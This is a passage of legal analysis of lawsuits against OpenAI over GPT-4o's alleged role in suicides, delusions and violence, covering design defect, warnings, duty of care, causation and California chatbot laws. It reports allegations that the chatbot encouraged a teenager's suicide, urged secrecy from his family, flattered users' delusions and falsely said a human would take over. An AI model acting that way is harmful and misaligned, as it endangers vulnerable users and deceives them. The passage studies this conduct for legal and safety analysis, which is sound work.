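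| Type of conversation | Fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o, rated by clinicians | Responses rated | Earlier GPT-5, automated score | Updated GPT-5, automated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 39% | 677 | 27% | 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 52% | 630 | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 42% | 507 | 50% | 97% |

The clinicians' ratings suggest that GPT-4o gave roughly twice as many undesired answers about suicide as the model that replaced it. But OpenAI published only the relative change, a 52% drop, which could mean a fall from 40 undesired answers in 100 to 19, or from 4 to about 2. A jury might see those very differently. OpenAI also picked conversations likely to go wrong, so the results don't show how often GPT-4o failed in ordinary use. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, and an answer could be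 "undesired" without being dangerous.

The automated scores are relevant to whether a safer design was feasible, though they don't directly measure GPT-4o. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the two versions date from August 15 and October 3, so the improvement took seven weeks. The plaintiffs can argue that OpenAI could have made similar progress with GPT-4o if it had prioritized mental health earlier. OpenAI can reply that the work involved a newer model and more than 170 clinicians over several months.

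The addendum also shows that GPT-5's accuracy on factual questions slipped from 46% to 44% after the update, a small loss even if the safety work caused it. The gains were smaller on OpenAI's standard tests for requests for self-harm instructions, where the share of acceptable answers rose from 80.5% to 89%. The updated model still failed about one in nine of those prompts, which were deliberately hard.

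### Tests by outside researchers

In an independent test for a 2025 paper in *Psychiatric Services*, Ryan McBain and colleagues at RAND, a research institute, asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each. Clinicians had sorted the questions by risk. None of the chatbots directly answered the questions at the highest risk level, but ChatGPT directly answered 78% of those one level below, compared with 69% for Claude and 20% for Gemini. Gemini's result suggests that a more cautious design was feasible, although a chatbot that rarely answers may also withhold useful information. The researchers asked only single questions, so their results are weak evidence of how the chatbots behave in conversations that last for months.

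In October 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, reported sending the same 120 prompts on subjects such as self-harm and eating disorders to GPT-4o and GPT-5. It judged 52 of GPT-4o's answers harmful and 63 of GPT-5's. OpenAI objected that the group had tested the model through its developer interface, without ChatGPT's extra safeguards, and before the October update. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that a newer model is a safer design.

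*The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), by Joshua Au Yeung and colleagues, tested eight models from several companies on 16 scripted conversations. A user's delusion gradually deepened over the 12 turns of each conversation. All eight models tended to go along with the delusions, and in 51 of the 128 runs the model never suggested help or otherwise stepped in.

OpenAI could use that study to argue that GPT-4o was no worse than its competitors. The maker of Barker's loader similarly argued that no competing loader of similar height came with stabilizing arms. Tobriner did not include industry practice among his factors. In 2018 the California Supreme Court held that juries may hear evidence of industry practice for some purposes, but following that practice is not a complete defense.

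### Ending conversations about self-harm

The Raines' experts could offer the automatic termination rule the family wants as the safer design, and the jury would weigh it against GPT-4o's instruction to stay in the conversation.

The gravity of the danger clearly favors the Raines, since the harm is death.

The likelihood of this harm is much harder to judge. OpenAI's weekly estimate of users who show signs of suicidal planning measures how many people bring such thoughts to ChatGPT, but nobody has published a figure for how many people its replies push closer to suicide. Because OpenAI has the burden of proof, the lack of a figure may hurt its case more than the Raines' case.

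Feasibility isn't much of an obstacle, because OpenAI could have built a hard stop for conversations about self-harm. It had a refusal rule in 2022 and a classifier that could detect messages about self-harm. In August 2025 Anthropic, a competitor, showed that the function was possible by giving some of its Claude models the ability to end abusive conversations. But Anthropic told those models not to use it when a user might be at imminent risk of self-harm, which shows that another developer thought a hard stop was the wrong response to this particular danger.

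The financial cost would be small, because a chatbot that stops talking uses less computing power. OpenAI would have to deal with complaints and might lose subscribers, but relying on that loss in court would be risky. Ulmer and colleagues, who defend companies, warn of trials in which plaintiffs tell the jury, "They didn't have to design it this way," and internal data show that people use a product less when its safeguards are visible.

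Most of the dispute would be about harm to the product and its users. A person who has told nobody else might feel rejected when the chat closes, and could open a new one or go to a less careful service. The rule would also cut off novelists, nurses and people worried about a friend. Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* for the Raines cites OpenAI's claim that its classifier detects self-harm content with up to 99.8% accuracy. Even if it were right 99.8% of the time, most of its flags would be false alarms, because OpenAI estimates that only 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts. In a million messages, it would catch 499 of the 500 that do and wrongly flag about 2,000 others. Alerts to relatives or the police would have the same problem.

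OpenAI thus has a reasonable chance of defending its design if the proposed alternative is a rule that ends every such conversation. The Raines would have a stronger case if they proposed a narrower rule. Once a user has mentioned suicidal thoughts, ChatGPT could refuse to give any information about suicide methods, even if the user says it is for fiction, while continuing to offer crisis contacts. It could end the ordinary chat only after the user describes an attempt, with a last message that directs the user to a person. Adam allegedly described four attempts in two weeks. Few novelists would trigger that rule, and OpenAI would have to explain what benefit outweighed the danger of letting GPT-4o continue the chat as before.

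### What OpenAI told its users

A product with a sound design can still be defective if its maker fails to warn about its risks. In 1991 the California Supreme Court held that a maker can be strictly liable for failing to warn only about risks that were known, or knowable from the best scientific knowledge available, when it distributed the product. The plaintiff must also show that ordinary users would not have recognized the danger and that the lack of a warning was a substantial factor in the harm.

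Evidence that OpenAI knew of some risk goes back to August 2024, when it published GPT-4o's system card. The company wrote that users might form social relationships with the model and need less human contact, and that the model's new voice features could strengthen this effect. That was a month before Adam Raine began using ChatGPT regularly. But dependence is a milder danger than suicide or delusion, and OpenAI will argue that nobody could have foreseen the more serious harms from what it knew then.

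That argument became harder to make on May 2, 2025, when OpenAI publicly linked sycophancy to mental health and risky behavior. It added that many more people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier, and that it had not made this use a primary focus. Adam had died three weeks before. Zane Shamblin and Stein-Erik Soelberg were still alive, so their families can argue that OpenAI kept offering the model after describing the danger itself.

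OpenAI told ordinary users much less. In a line beneath the chat box, it said that ChatGPT could make mistakes and advised people to check important information. This warning covered wrong answers, but not the risk that the model might confirm a delusion or become harder to stop using as a conversation grew longer. The company also admitted that it had not announced the April update in advance and had said too little about the changes in its release notes. It promised in a blog post to explain known limitations in future, but users would have had to look for the post to see this.

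Kerschner and colleagues advise AI companies to consider giving warnings at moments of heightened risk, repeating them during long sessions and writing versions for minors and their parents. The plaintiffs could cite this advice as a close description of the warnings that were missing. The same lawyers expect companies to argue that the risks were obvious, especially to frequent users, and to rely on disclaimers of medical or professional advice. But in the delusion cases, long use allegedly made people trust ChatGPT more.

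The plaintiffs also have to show that a warning would have changed the outcome. Mathias Habib's father told reporters, "If my son knew that there was a risk, he wouldn't have touched it", according to The San Francisco Focal. He may be right, but nearly every bereaved parent would believe the same, and teenagers ignore many warnings. The plaintiffs can more easily argue that a warning to parents would have made a difference. Habib's father says that the family never worried about ChatGPT, and a parent who had known of the risk might have checked the chats. This argument is weaker for the families of adults such as Shamblin, who lived on their own.

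### Later fixes as evidence

The plaintiffs would like to show a jury that OpenAI has changed several of the things they complain about, but section 1151 of California's Evidence Code normally prevents this. As quoted in FindLaw's *California Code, Evidence Code*, it makes safety measures taken after an event "inadmissible to prove negligence or culpable conduct". Lawmakers feared that people would delay repairs if a repair could be treated as an admission of fault.

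In *Ault v. International Harvester Co* (1974), the state's Supreme Court refused to apply this rule to strict liability. A Scout vehicle had plunged 500 feet into a canyon, and its passenger blamed the aluminum-alloy gear box. The manufacturer switched to iron three years after the accident. The court held that jurors could properly hear about the switch and let their $700,000 award stand. Justice Mosk wrote that strict liability concerns the product and not the maker's fault, so the words "negligence or culpable conduct" did not cover it. He also thought it unrealistic that a mass producer would leave a dangerous product unimproved, and risk many more lawsuits, just to keep one piece of evidence from a jury. OpenAI's behavior fits his prediction, since it announced crisis routing a week after the Raines sued.

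Under Ault, the plaintiffs could offer the routing system, the break reminders and the October update as evidence that safer designs were feasible. OpenAI might respond with the argument from Justice William Clark's dissent that manufacturers change products for many reasons, such as cost and sales, and that jurors who hear of a single change may wrongly treat it as an admission. Carmakers make hundreds of changes a year without conceding that last year's model was defective. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, and it could argue that a jury should hesitate to treat any one of them as an admission.

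How the plaintiffs can use this evidence also depends on whether ChatGPT is a product. If Schulman rules that it is a service, section 1151 will apply to the remaining negligence claims, and the plaintiffs could use later fixes only for purposes other than proving negligence, such as showing that a precaution was feasible. If strict liability and negligence claims go to trial together, he would probably have to tell jurors to consider the fixes for the first and disregard them for the second, an instruction that is difficult to follow.

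Section 1151 covers only measures taken after the event in question. OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic update after Adam Raine's death but before Shamblin's and Soelberg's, so the plaintiffs in those later cases can use the withdrawal to show what the company already knew, and to prove negligence as well. Every change described here came before Mathias Habib died in April 2026, so his father will have to show what was still wrong with ChatGPT after those changes.

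Ault is now a minority position. *§ 13.07 Strict Liability Cases*, part of a legal reference work, notes that a 1997 amendment extended the federal exclusion rule to strict liability. The suit by Soelberg's estate is in federal court and, Daily Journal reports, includes a strict liability claim. The estate therefore probably couldn't use the September and October 2025 changes to prove a defect, though it could use them to show that such changes were feasible if OpenAI disputed that. In the state case over his mother's killing, First County Bank could present the same changes to a jury as evidence that GPT-4o was defective.

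## Did OpenAI have a duty to end the conversation or call for help?

Whether or not ChatGPT is a product, the negligence claims will fail if OpenAI owed no duty of care. The complaints tend to describe a single long failure, in which GPT-4o kept talking and no one intervened, but they contain three possible duties: to keep the chatbot from making a crisis worse, to end a conversation once it became dangerous, and to alert a human. California law gives the families good support for the first duty, less for the second, and little for the third.

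### No general duty to rescue

In California, as in most American states, a passer-by who sees a stranger drowning has no legal duty to throw a rope. People must take reasonable care not to injure others, but they usually don't have to protect others from danger. The main exceptions apply when the defendant created the danger, had a special relationship with the victim or the attacker, or voluntarily began to help.

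In Brown v. USA Taekwondo (2021), a suit by athletes whose coach had sexually abused them, the California Supreme Court set out the steps for deciding whether a defendant owed a duty. A plaintiff who alleges a failure to protect must first show that the case fits an exception to the general rule that there is no duty to protect others. If it does, the judge weighs the policy factors from Rowland v. Christian (1968), which can limit a duty but can't create one. When the defendant's own conduct caused the danger, the defendant owes a duty unless it persuades the judge to make an exception. Much therefore depends on whether GPT-4o created the danger to its users or only failed to protect them from it.

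### Creating the danger

The families' best precedent is Weirum v. RKO General (1975). A Los Angeles radio station with a large teenage audience sent a disc jockey around the area in a conspicuous red car and offered cash to the first listener to reach him. Two teenagers raced after him on the freeway and forced another car off the road, killing its driver. The California Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the station. The court didn't need to find a special relationship, because the station had created the risk. The teenagers' recklessness didn't excuse the station, because the station should have foreseen it.

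Some of the messages in the complaints fit this reasoning well, because a parent can object to them without claiming that OpenAI had a duty to rescue anyone. ChatGPT allegedly asked Adam Raine not to leave evidence where his family might see it and stop him. When he worried that his parents would blame themselves, it allegedly replied, "That doesn't mean you owe them survival", a line quoted in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*.

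OpenAI has useful precedents too. In Modisette v. Apple (2018), a driver using FaceTime crashed into a family's car and killed a five-year-old girl. Apple had patented a way to lock out drivers but had not used it. A California appellate court found that Apple owed the family no duty, largely because the link between its design and the crash was too remote. In Dyroff v. Ultimate Software (2019), a federal appeals court applying California law also found no duty. The website in that case had recommended discussion groups to a man looking for heroin and emailed him when someone replied. The court reasoned that the site had not created the danger because those features worked the same way whatever people were discussing.

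These two cases help OpenAI most against complaints about memory and constant availability. They help less against complaints about encouragement, because neither FaceTime nor the website wrote anything to the person who died or to the person who caused the death.

Failing to end a conversation is harder to classify as an act or an omission. Unlike a bystander who does nothing, OpenAI's system wrote every new reply, and the company had instructed the model not to quit. A judge could reasonably treat a duty to disengage as a limit on OpenAI's own continuing conduct. But if each reply was careful and pointed toward help, continuing the conversation would not have made anyone worse off. The families therefore need evidence that long conversations were dangerous in themselves, and OpenAI's admission that its safeguards can weaken in them is a good start.

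Calling a parent or a crisis service is plainly a form of rescue. For that the families need one of the other exceptions.

### Pastors, therapists and chatbots

In Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California (1976), a patient told a psychologist at a university hospital that he intended to kill a young woman he didn't name but who was easy to identify. Campus police briefly detained him, then released him. Nobody warned Tatiana Tarasoff or her family, and two months later the patient killed her. The California Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows or should know that a patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. The duty came from the therapist's relationship with the patient.

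Nally v. Grace Community Church (1988) is much closer to the GPT-4o cases, and it favors OpenAI. Kenneth Nally, 24, had received counseling from pastors at his church. After a first suicide attempt, he told two of them in the hospital that he was sorry it had failed. The pastors didn't tell the hospital staff, who they assumed already knew his state of mind. He died soon after his release, and his parents sued. The California Supreme Court held that counselors who are not therapists have no duty to refer a suicidal person to professional help. It said that knowing of a danger doesn't by itself create a special relationship, that the pastors had no control over Nally, and that liability might discourage people from offering counsel.

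OpenAI can argue that a chatbot is at most a non-therapist counselor, and that GPT-4o did more than Nally required because it repeatedly gave Adam Raine crisis resources. The families can respond that the pastors in Nally had urged the man they counseled to see doctors, and several doctors had seen him. Adam allegedly told only ChatGPT about some of his suicide attempts, and it discouraged him from telling his mother more. Nally also concerned a failure to refer someone for help, so it gives OpenAI little protection against claims that ChatGPT encouraged suicide.

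The court's worry about discouraging counsel deserves some weight here, since many people confide in chatbots. But the church gave free counsel to people its pastors knew, while OpenAI sells subscriptions and could change how the model responds to every suicidal user at once.

The Raines and the Shamblins say that ChatGPT in effect practiced psychotherapy without a license. Even if that made Tarasoff relevant, it wouldn't help them much in arguing that OpenAI had to call for help. In Bellah v. Greenson (1978), a California appellate court refused to require a psychiatrist to warn parents that their daughter was suicidal, because Tarasoff concerned violence against others. The court did accept that a psychiatrist who fails to take reasonable steps to prevent a patient's suicide may be liable for malpractice. Requiring OpenAI to call Adam's parents would thus impose a duty on a chatbot company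 that the Bellah court declined to impose on a psychiatrist.

A more recent case, decided by the California Supreme Court in 2018, offers the families another route. The court held that universities owe students reasonable protection from foreseeable violence in class, after a UCLA student with delusions stabbed a classmate in a chemistry laboratory. To decide whether there was a special relationship, the court looked for dependence on one side and control on the other. Adam called ChatGPT his "primary lifeline", and OpenAI controlled his account and the model's replies and memory, but not where he went or what he did at home. The court also said that such relationships have boundaries and don't extend to the public at large, which makes the argument harder to make for a service with more than 900 million weekly users. A relationship limited to minors, or to users who had disclosed a suicide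 attempt, would be easier to defend.

Massachusetts has adopted a rule of similar scope. Also in 2018, its highest court held that a university that actually knows of a student's recent suicide attempt or stated plan for suicide must take reasonable steps, which can include contacting the student's emergency contact. The decision doesn't bind Schulman, and a university knows its students far better than OpenAI knows its users. But the decision shows how a court can impose a duty to escalate without requiring an institution to watch everyone.

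### When a company offers to help

Someone who starts to help must use reasonable care, at least if the effort increases the danger or leads others to rely on it. In 2022 a California appellate court applied this rule to a check on a hotel guest. A husband who couldn't reach his wife by phone asked the front desk to check on her. A maintenance worker looked in and reported the room empty, but she was on the floor with a brain aneurysm, and hours passed before anyone found her. The court let the claim against the worker's employer go forward.

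The message telling Zane Shamblin that a human would take over is the nearest equivalent in these cases. If OpenAI scripted it, the company told a suicidal man that help was coming when it wasn't. His parents would still have to show that the message increased the danger or that he relied on it. Michael Lines's claim of negligent undertaking is based on the same rule.

General promises about safety are a much weaker basis for a duty, as Kerschner and colleagues argue. The parental controls OpenAI introduced in September 2025 are more specific. A parent who links an account and expects an alert may watch a child less closely, and if the alert never comes, that parent has a better claim than the Raines do on this theory. Offering more protection therefore increases OpenAI's legal risk, though it can limit that risk by accurately describing what the alerts will and won't detect.

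Ending the conversation also carries legal risk under the same doctrine, because a helper who gives up partway can be liable for leaving someone worse off than before. If ChatGPT had spent months becoming a teenager's main confidant and then closed the chat during a crisis, his family could sue over that as well. The safer course is to stop the ordinary conversation and connect the user with a person.

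### Does a flag count as knowledge?

The Raines say that OpenAI's classifier flagged hundreds of Adam's messages. It is uncertain whether the flags existed at the time, and even if they did, there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI read them. Courts normally treat a company as knowing what its employees learn at work, but a classifier is not an employee, so its flags may not count as OpenAI's knowledge.

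Whether anyone at OpenAI saw the scores may not matter much for an ordinary negligence claim, because a company can be liable for what it should have known. The families could argue that a company able to score every message for self-harm should have noticed a teenager whose messages produced 377 flags. But punitive damages in California generally require an officer, director or managing agent to have known of the danger or approved the conduct, so a score that nobody saw would not be enough.

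*Nally* is the larger obstacle. Nally himself told the pastors that he wanted to die, and they still had no duty to refer him. Flags can help prove that harm was foreseeable, but they don't create a special relationship.

OpenAI could also argue that if detecting suicidal users creates liability, companies will stop trying to detect them. California has partly removed the incentive to stop. Its 2025 law on companion chatbots requires operators to respond when a user expresses suicidal thoughts, which they can't do without detecting them. From July 2027, operators must also report how many crisis referrals they issued and use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal ideation.

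### The Rowland factors

In Rowland, a guest cut his hand on a broken faucet that his host knew about and hadn't mentioned. The court listed the factors that can justify an exception to the ordinary duty of care: how foreseeable the harm was, how certain it is that the plaintiff was injured, how closely the defendant's conduct was connected to the injury, moral blame, the prevention of future harm, the burden on the defendant and the community, and insurance.

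Later decisions require judges to apply these factors to a category of cases rather than the facts of one, so Schulman would ask whether developers of general chatbots owe a duty to users who disclose suicidal thoughts. The details of Adam's last weeks therefore matter more to whether OpenAI breached a duty than to whether it had one.

Foreseeability favors the families, because OpenAI wrote instructions for this situation. The certainty of injury is obvious in the death cases and less so in Allan Brooks's. The closeness of the connection between the conversation and the death is in dispute, because the person's own act comes between them. Moral blame depends on what discovery shows about who knew of the risk and when. Insurance is unlikely to be decisive.

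The remaining considerations depend on which duty the families propose. A rule against encouraging suicide would prevent harm with little burden, and it is hard to think of a useful service it would eliminate. Requiring the model to withhold dangerous information from a user who has disclosed suicidal thoughts would be slightly more burdensome. Under a duty to notify someone, OpenAI would have to rely on a detector that makes mistakes to identify users at risk, then decide whom to contact and reveal private conversations.

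### A hypothetical on false alarms

Suppose a chatbot has 1,000,000 weekly users and 0.15% of them, or 1,500 people, are in crisis. That share comes from OpenAI's weekly estimate. A detector catches 90% of the people in crisis and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. These error rates are invented, and a real system could do better or worse. The second row shows the same detector with a much stricter threshold.

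| Detector | In crisis and flagged | In crisis and missed | Wrongly flagged | Alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, flags 1% of others | 1,350 | 150 | 9,985 | 12% |
| Catches 50%, flags 0.01% of others | 750 | 750 | about 100 | 88% |

With the looser threshold, seven or eight people who are not in crisis receive an alert for every one who is. That is probably acceptable if the alert shows a crisis-line number on the screen, but it is unacceptable if the alert sends a police officer to the person's door.

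Human reviewers could check the alerts first. At ten minutes each, the 11,335 alerts in the first row would take about 1,900 hours a week, or about 47 full-time reviewers. Scaling up to 900 million users would require more than 42,000 people to read users' private conversations. The stricter threshold would need a small fraction of that staff, but it would miss half of the people in danger.

The arithmetic is a strong argument against a duty to report every sign of suicidal thinking, but a weaker one against a duty limited to cases where a user describes an attempt or a plan for that night. Such statements are rarer and easier to recognize. Their families say that Adam Raine and Zane Shamblin each made them several times.

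### Unwanted help

An alert can do harm even when the user is at risk. Police checks sometimes frighten people or end in a struggle, and involuntary hospitalization can make someone less willing to ask for help again. Some teenagers have good reason not to want their parents told. Users who learn that ChatGPT reports them may stop confiding in it, and these may be the users who have nobody else to tell.

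Zane Shamblin's case shows how uncertain the benefit of calling for help is. He died five weeks after police checked on him at his parents' request. ChatGPT had allegedly called the check a violation, so his parents can argue that it might have helped if the chatbot hadn't undermined it. In Stein-Erik Soelberg's case, the obvious relative to call was his mother, whom he later killed. A warning might have saved her, or made him more suspicious of her.

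Privacy law doesn't rule out calling for help. A federal statute on stored communications lets providers disclose messages to the authorities if they believe in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. It isn't settled that the statute covers chatbots, and it doesn't require disclosure, so OpenAI could have been allowed to call for help without having a duty to do so.

### The assisted-suicide statute

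In their negligence per se claims, the plaintiffs try to use criminal law to set the standard of conduct. Under section 669 of California's Evidence Code, a court presumes that a defendant was careless if the defendant violated a statute, the violation caused the injury, the statute was meant to prevent that kind of injury, and the victim belonged to the group it protects. The defendant can rebut this presumption by showing that it did what a reasonable person trying to obey the law would have done.

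Section 401 of the Penal Code makes it a felony to deliberately aid, advise or encourage another person to commit suicide. The families can easily show that the statute protects suicidal people from encouragement, but it is harder to show that anyone encouraged them deliberately. A language model can produce an encouraging sentence, but the statute punishes persons, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have known that Adam Raine or Zane Shamblin existed. The families might argue that OpenAI deliberately told its model to stay in these conversations, though intending to keep a conversation going falls short of intending to encourage a death.

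A 1988 decision makes this harder still. Parents whose son had died after listening to Ozzy Osbourne's music invoked section 401 against the singer and his record company. The appellate court rejected the claim because the section requires intentional participation in the events leading to a particular suicide. ChatGPT was far more involved in Shamblin's last night than a record could be, but that involvement doesn't establish intent. A California law in force since January 2026 bars developers from defending themselves by saying that their AI acted autonomously, but it doesn't establish intent either.

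The Shamblins' reliance on the manslaughter section partly avoids the problem, because involuntary manslaughter requires extreme carelessness, not intent to harm. But they would have to prove more than in an ordinary negligence claim, so negligence per se would not make their case easier. California courts also treat negligence per se as a way of proving carelessness, not as a source of duty, so it can't save a claim that fails because OpenAI owed no duty. Section 401 may help the families more as evidence of public policy, since a state that makes encouraging suicide a felony is unlikely to allow companies to be careless about it.

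### California's companion chatbot law

Since January 2026, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) has barred operators from letting a companion chatbot talk to users unless they maintain a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and operators must publish its details online.

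A person injured by a violation can sue for a court order, attorney's fees, and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. The act doesn't specify whether the violation is lacking a protocol or each reply the protocol should have stopped. It also doesn't mention ending a conversation or contacting a relative. ChatGPT's referrals to crisis lines would probably meet the act's minimum requirements, although a plaintiff could argue that a protocol that fails in long conversations doesn't prevent much.

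It is uncertain whether the law covers ChatGPT. The law defines a companion chatbot as one that gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship across several interactions. This definition depends on what the system can do, so OpenAI's description of ChatGPT as a general-purpose tool does not settle the question. The law excludes bots used for productivity and technical assistance only if they have no other use. GPT-4o seems to fit the definition easily, given its memory and its "i love you" messages.

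The law firm ZwillGen thinks the definition is probably meant to cover most general-purpose language models. Crowell, another law firm, expected in *California's Chatbot Bill May Impose Substantial Compliance Burdens on Many Companies* that plaintiffs would argue that any human-like chatbot qualifies. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* predicts continuing uncertainty, especially for general-purpose systems. The legislative history is mixed. One California Legislature analysis contrasted general-use models such as ChatGPT with platforms marketed as companions, while a California Assembly committee named ChatGPT among the systems that raised concern. The plaintiffs' reading fits the wording better, but no court appears to have ruled on it.

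The law took effect too late for most of the coordinated cases. Adam Raine, Zane Shamblin and Soelberg all died in 2025, and California statutes don't normally apply to earlier conduct. GPT-4o remained in ChatGPT for only about six weeks after the law took effect. Mathias Habib's father could try to use the law, since his son died in April 2026, but he would have to show that it protected a boy from Lebanon. The law preserves duties under other laws, so OpenAI can't argue that it replaced ordinary negligence law.

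### Emma v. Google

A suit against Google may determine what the act covers. In early November 2026 the parents of a 13-year-old girl in North Carolina, whom the complaint calls Emma, sued the company in Santa Clara County. *Emma v. Google* (2026), an account by her lawyers at EdTech Law Center, alleges that Google's AI Mode, a chatbot in its search engine, persuaded her that she had several severe psychological disorders, helped her plan her suicide and funeral, and coached her to hide her distress. She used it on a laptop from her school, and by March she was exchanging thousands of messages a month with it. The claims include defective design, failure to warn, negligence and breach of the companion chatbot law.

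Emma survived because a different program alerted someone. *Google sued over suicide-related AI chats on school computer* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that on March 17 the school's monitoring software flagged a document titled "Funeral". The alert went to a counselor who had left the school nine months earlier but was still receiving alerts because of a faulty setting. Emma's mother logged in to the school account and watched her write a farewell note, and her father stepped in. Emma's lawyers can use this to show that escalation works. Google can reply that a school knows which parents to call, and that even so the warning got through partly by luck.

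Google told the news agency AFP that AI Mode has safeguards against self-harm and attempts to get around them. 凤凰网's *谷歌遭家长起诉* (2026), a Chinese report based on Reuters, says Google has moved the case to federal court and was reviewing the claims.

The statutory claim faces two difficulties that a Californian's suit against OpenAI might avoid. Emma lives in North Carolina, and courts presume that California's statutes don't apply to harm outside the state, although the act defines an operator as anyone who offers a companion chatbot to a user in California. AI Mode is also part of a search engine, so it is less like most people's idea of a companion than ChatGPT is. If the court finds that the act covers AI Mode, OpenAI will have trouble arguing that it doesn't cover ChatGPT. A ruling for Google might rest on either difficulty and leave open whether the act covers ChatGPT.

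### Adam's Law

In September 2026 California went further for children with a statute officially named "Adam's Law", which GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces. Most of its safety duties begin in July 2027. If an operator determines that there is a credible and imminent threat that a child will attempt suicide or self-harm, it must do at least one of two things. It can notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, unless that would put the child at risk of serious harm, or it can give the child a direct way to connect to a crisis line. An operator may choose the crisis line every time, so even this law doesn't always require it to tell a parent.

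The law also requires reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from discouraging a child from taking safety concerns to an appropriate adult, which is close to what ChatGPT allegedly did to Adam. By default, a child's session may last no more than an hour, whatever the child has written. LegiPlex describes a separate proposal, Assembly Bill 1988, that would apply when a user credibly expresses a crisis. The chatbot would then direct the user to human help and stop responding for 20 minutes.

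The office of Steve Padilla, the senator behind Adam's Law, says families can sue over violations of the law's rules on crisis referrals, parental notice, default settings and harmful replies. The Senate passed the bill 39 to 0 and the Assembly passed it 64 to 4.

Earlier versions of the bill imposed a general duty to ensure that a companion chatbot posed no unreasonable risk of certain harms to minors, according to the bill history kept by CalMatters (2026). The final version replaced that duty with specific obligations. OpenAI could argue that the legislature considered a broad duty and rejected it. The families could answer that lawmakers drop language for many reasons, including the belief that the courts are already dealing with the matter.

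### Victims who never used ChatGPT

First County Bank is suing over the death of Suzanne Adams, whose son, Soelberg, killed her. Adams had no conversation with ChatGPT for OpenAI to end, and California's limits on Tarasoff weaken any claim that OpenAI should have warned her. Therapists there are now liable for failing to protect a victim only if the patient told them of a serious threat against someone they could reasonably identify. If Soelberg's chats contain no such threat, even a psychiatrist would have owed Adams no warning. The bank has a stronger argument under Weirum, where the man who died was not taking part in the radio contest. A company that carelessly creates a danger can owe a duty to people outside the conversation, and the bank alleges that ChatGPT strengthened the delusion that led Soelberg to kill his mother.

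OpenAI had far more warning in *Doe*. Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026) alleges that GPT-4o convinced a 53-year-old entrepreneur that he had discovered a cure for sleep apnea, and rated him a "level 10 in sanity". He used it to produce clinical-sounding reports about Doe, his former girlfriend, and sent them to her family and colleagues. One report gave him an integrity score of 96% and her 26%.

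On August 28, 2025, OpenAI closed his account for activity involving "Mass Casualty Weapons". It rejected his appeal the same day, but restored the account the next day and apologized. He then emailed the company a link to one of the reports, which named Doe. On November 13, she reported him to OpenAI and asked for a permanent ban. OpenAI replied that her report was "extremely serious and troubling", and she says she heard nothing more. Threats followed, and in January 2026 police arrested him on charges that included communicating bomb threats.

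If this is accurate, OpenAI can't say that a classifier flagged the account but no employee knew of the danger, because at least one employee seems to have answered Doe's report. Her evidence about the August decision to restore the account is weaker. She doesn't have the chat logs, and her claim that a member of the safety team reviewed the account appears to be an inference from OpenAI's emails. The complaint's introduction says that the account already contained a conversation titled "Violence list expansion" when OpenAI restored it, but the screenshot showing that title dates from about September 25, nearly a month later. A flag about weapons also gave OpenAI only imperfect notice of stalking.

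Doe leads with negligent entrustment because she needed OpenAI to stop supplying the man with a tool. She had little need for a warning, since she knew about the danger before OpenAI did. Courts usually apply negligent entrustment to people who lend a car to a reckless driver. The doctrine suits her facts because it treats restoring the account as an act by OpenAI, so she may not need to show a special relationship. OpenAI can object that the doctrine concerns physical things, and that a stalker can write abusive reports without ChatGPT.

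In the suits over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, by contrast, OpenAI denies having had any warning. In September 2026 it asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss a woman's claim that ChatGPT had encouraged the gunman. According to Law360, the company argues that it could not have known about his plan and had no duty to give anyone a warning that might have stopped him. A survivor had filed a separate federal suit in August against OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*). OpenAI has also raised a free-speech defense, which a victim's widow disputes (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

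OpenAI's argument is fairly strong if the gunman never revealed his plan, and much weaker if the chats show him asking for help with it. Florida law may also be less favorable to the company than California's. Florida courts ask whether the defendant's conduct created a foreseeable zone of risk, which can make a duty easier to establish before trial.

In November 2026, a California appeals court refused to revive negligence and nuisance claims by four school districts against social media companies, Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits* reports. OpenAI could cite the ruling as precedent, but it fits the Adams and Doe cases poorly because the districts sued over the effects of harm to their students. Adams was killed and Doe was stalked, so their claims concern injuries to the victims themselves.

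## Did ChatGPT cause the deaths and delusions?

To win, the families must prove that GPT-4o was defective or that OpenAI was careless, and that this caused the harm. California law splits causation into two questions. The first, cause in fact, is whether the harm would have happened anyway. The second, legal cause, is whether OpenAI should be liable even if the harm would not have happened otherwise. The second question arises because in most of the death cases the last act was the user's own.

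### Would it have happened anyway?

California judges tell jurors that a defendant's conduct caused a harm if it was a "substantial factor" in bringing it about. The state's standard instruction defines this as a factor that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm. It must be more than remote or trivial, but it doesn't have to be the only cause. In most cases, conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it.

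This test suits the families fairly well, because suicide usually has several causes. OpenAI's claim that Adam Raine had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT doesn't defeat his parents' case by itself. The law also holds defendants responsible for harm they cause to unusually vulnerable people, so OpenAI can't escape liability by showing that a less vulnerable teenager would not have been harmed. If a user was already ill, however, the company owes damages only for making the illness worse.

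Causation depends on whether the harm would have happened if OpenAI had designed ChatGPT to be reasonably safe, not on whether it would have happened without chatbots. A user who would never have confided in a more reserved chatbot may have a strong claim, but one who would have become delusional even while talking to a careful chatbot can't blame sycophancy.

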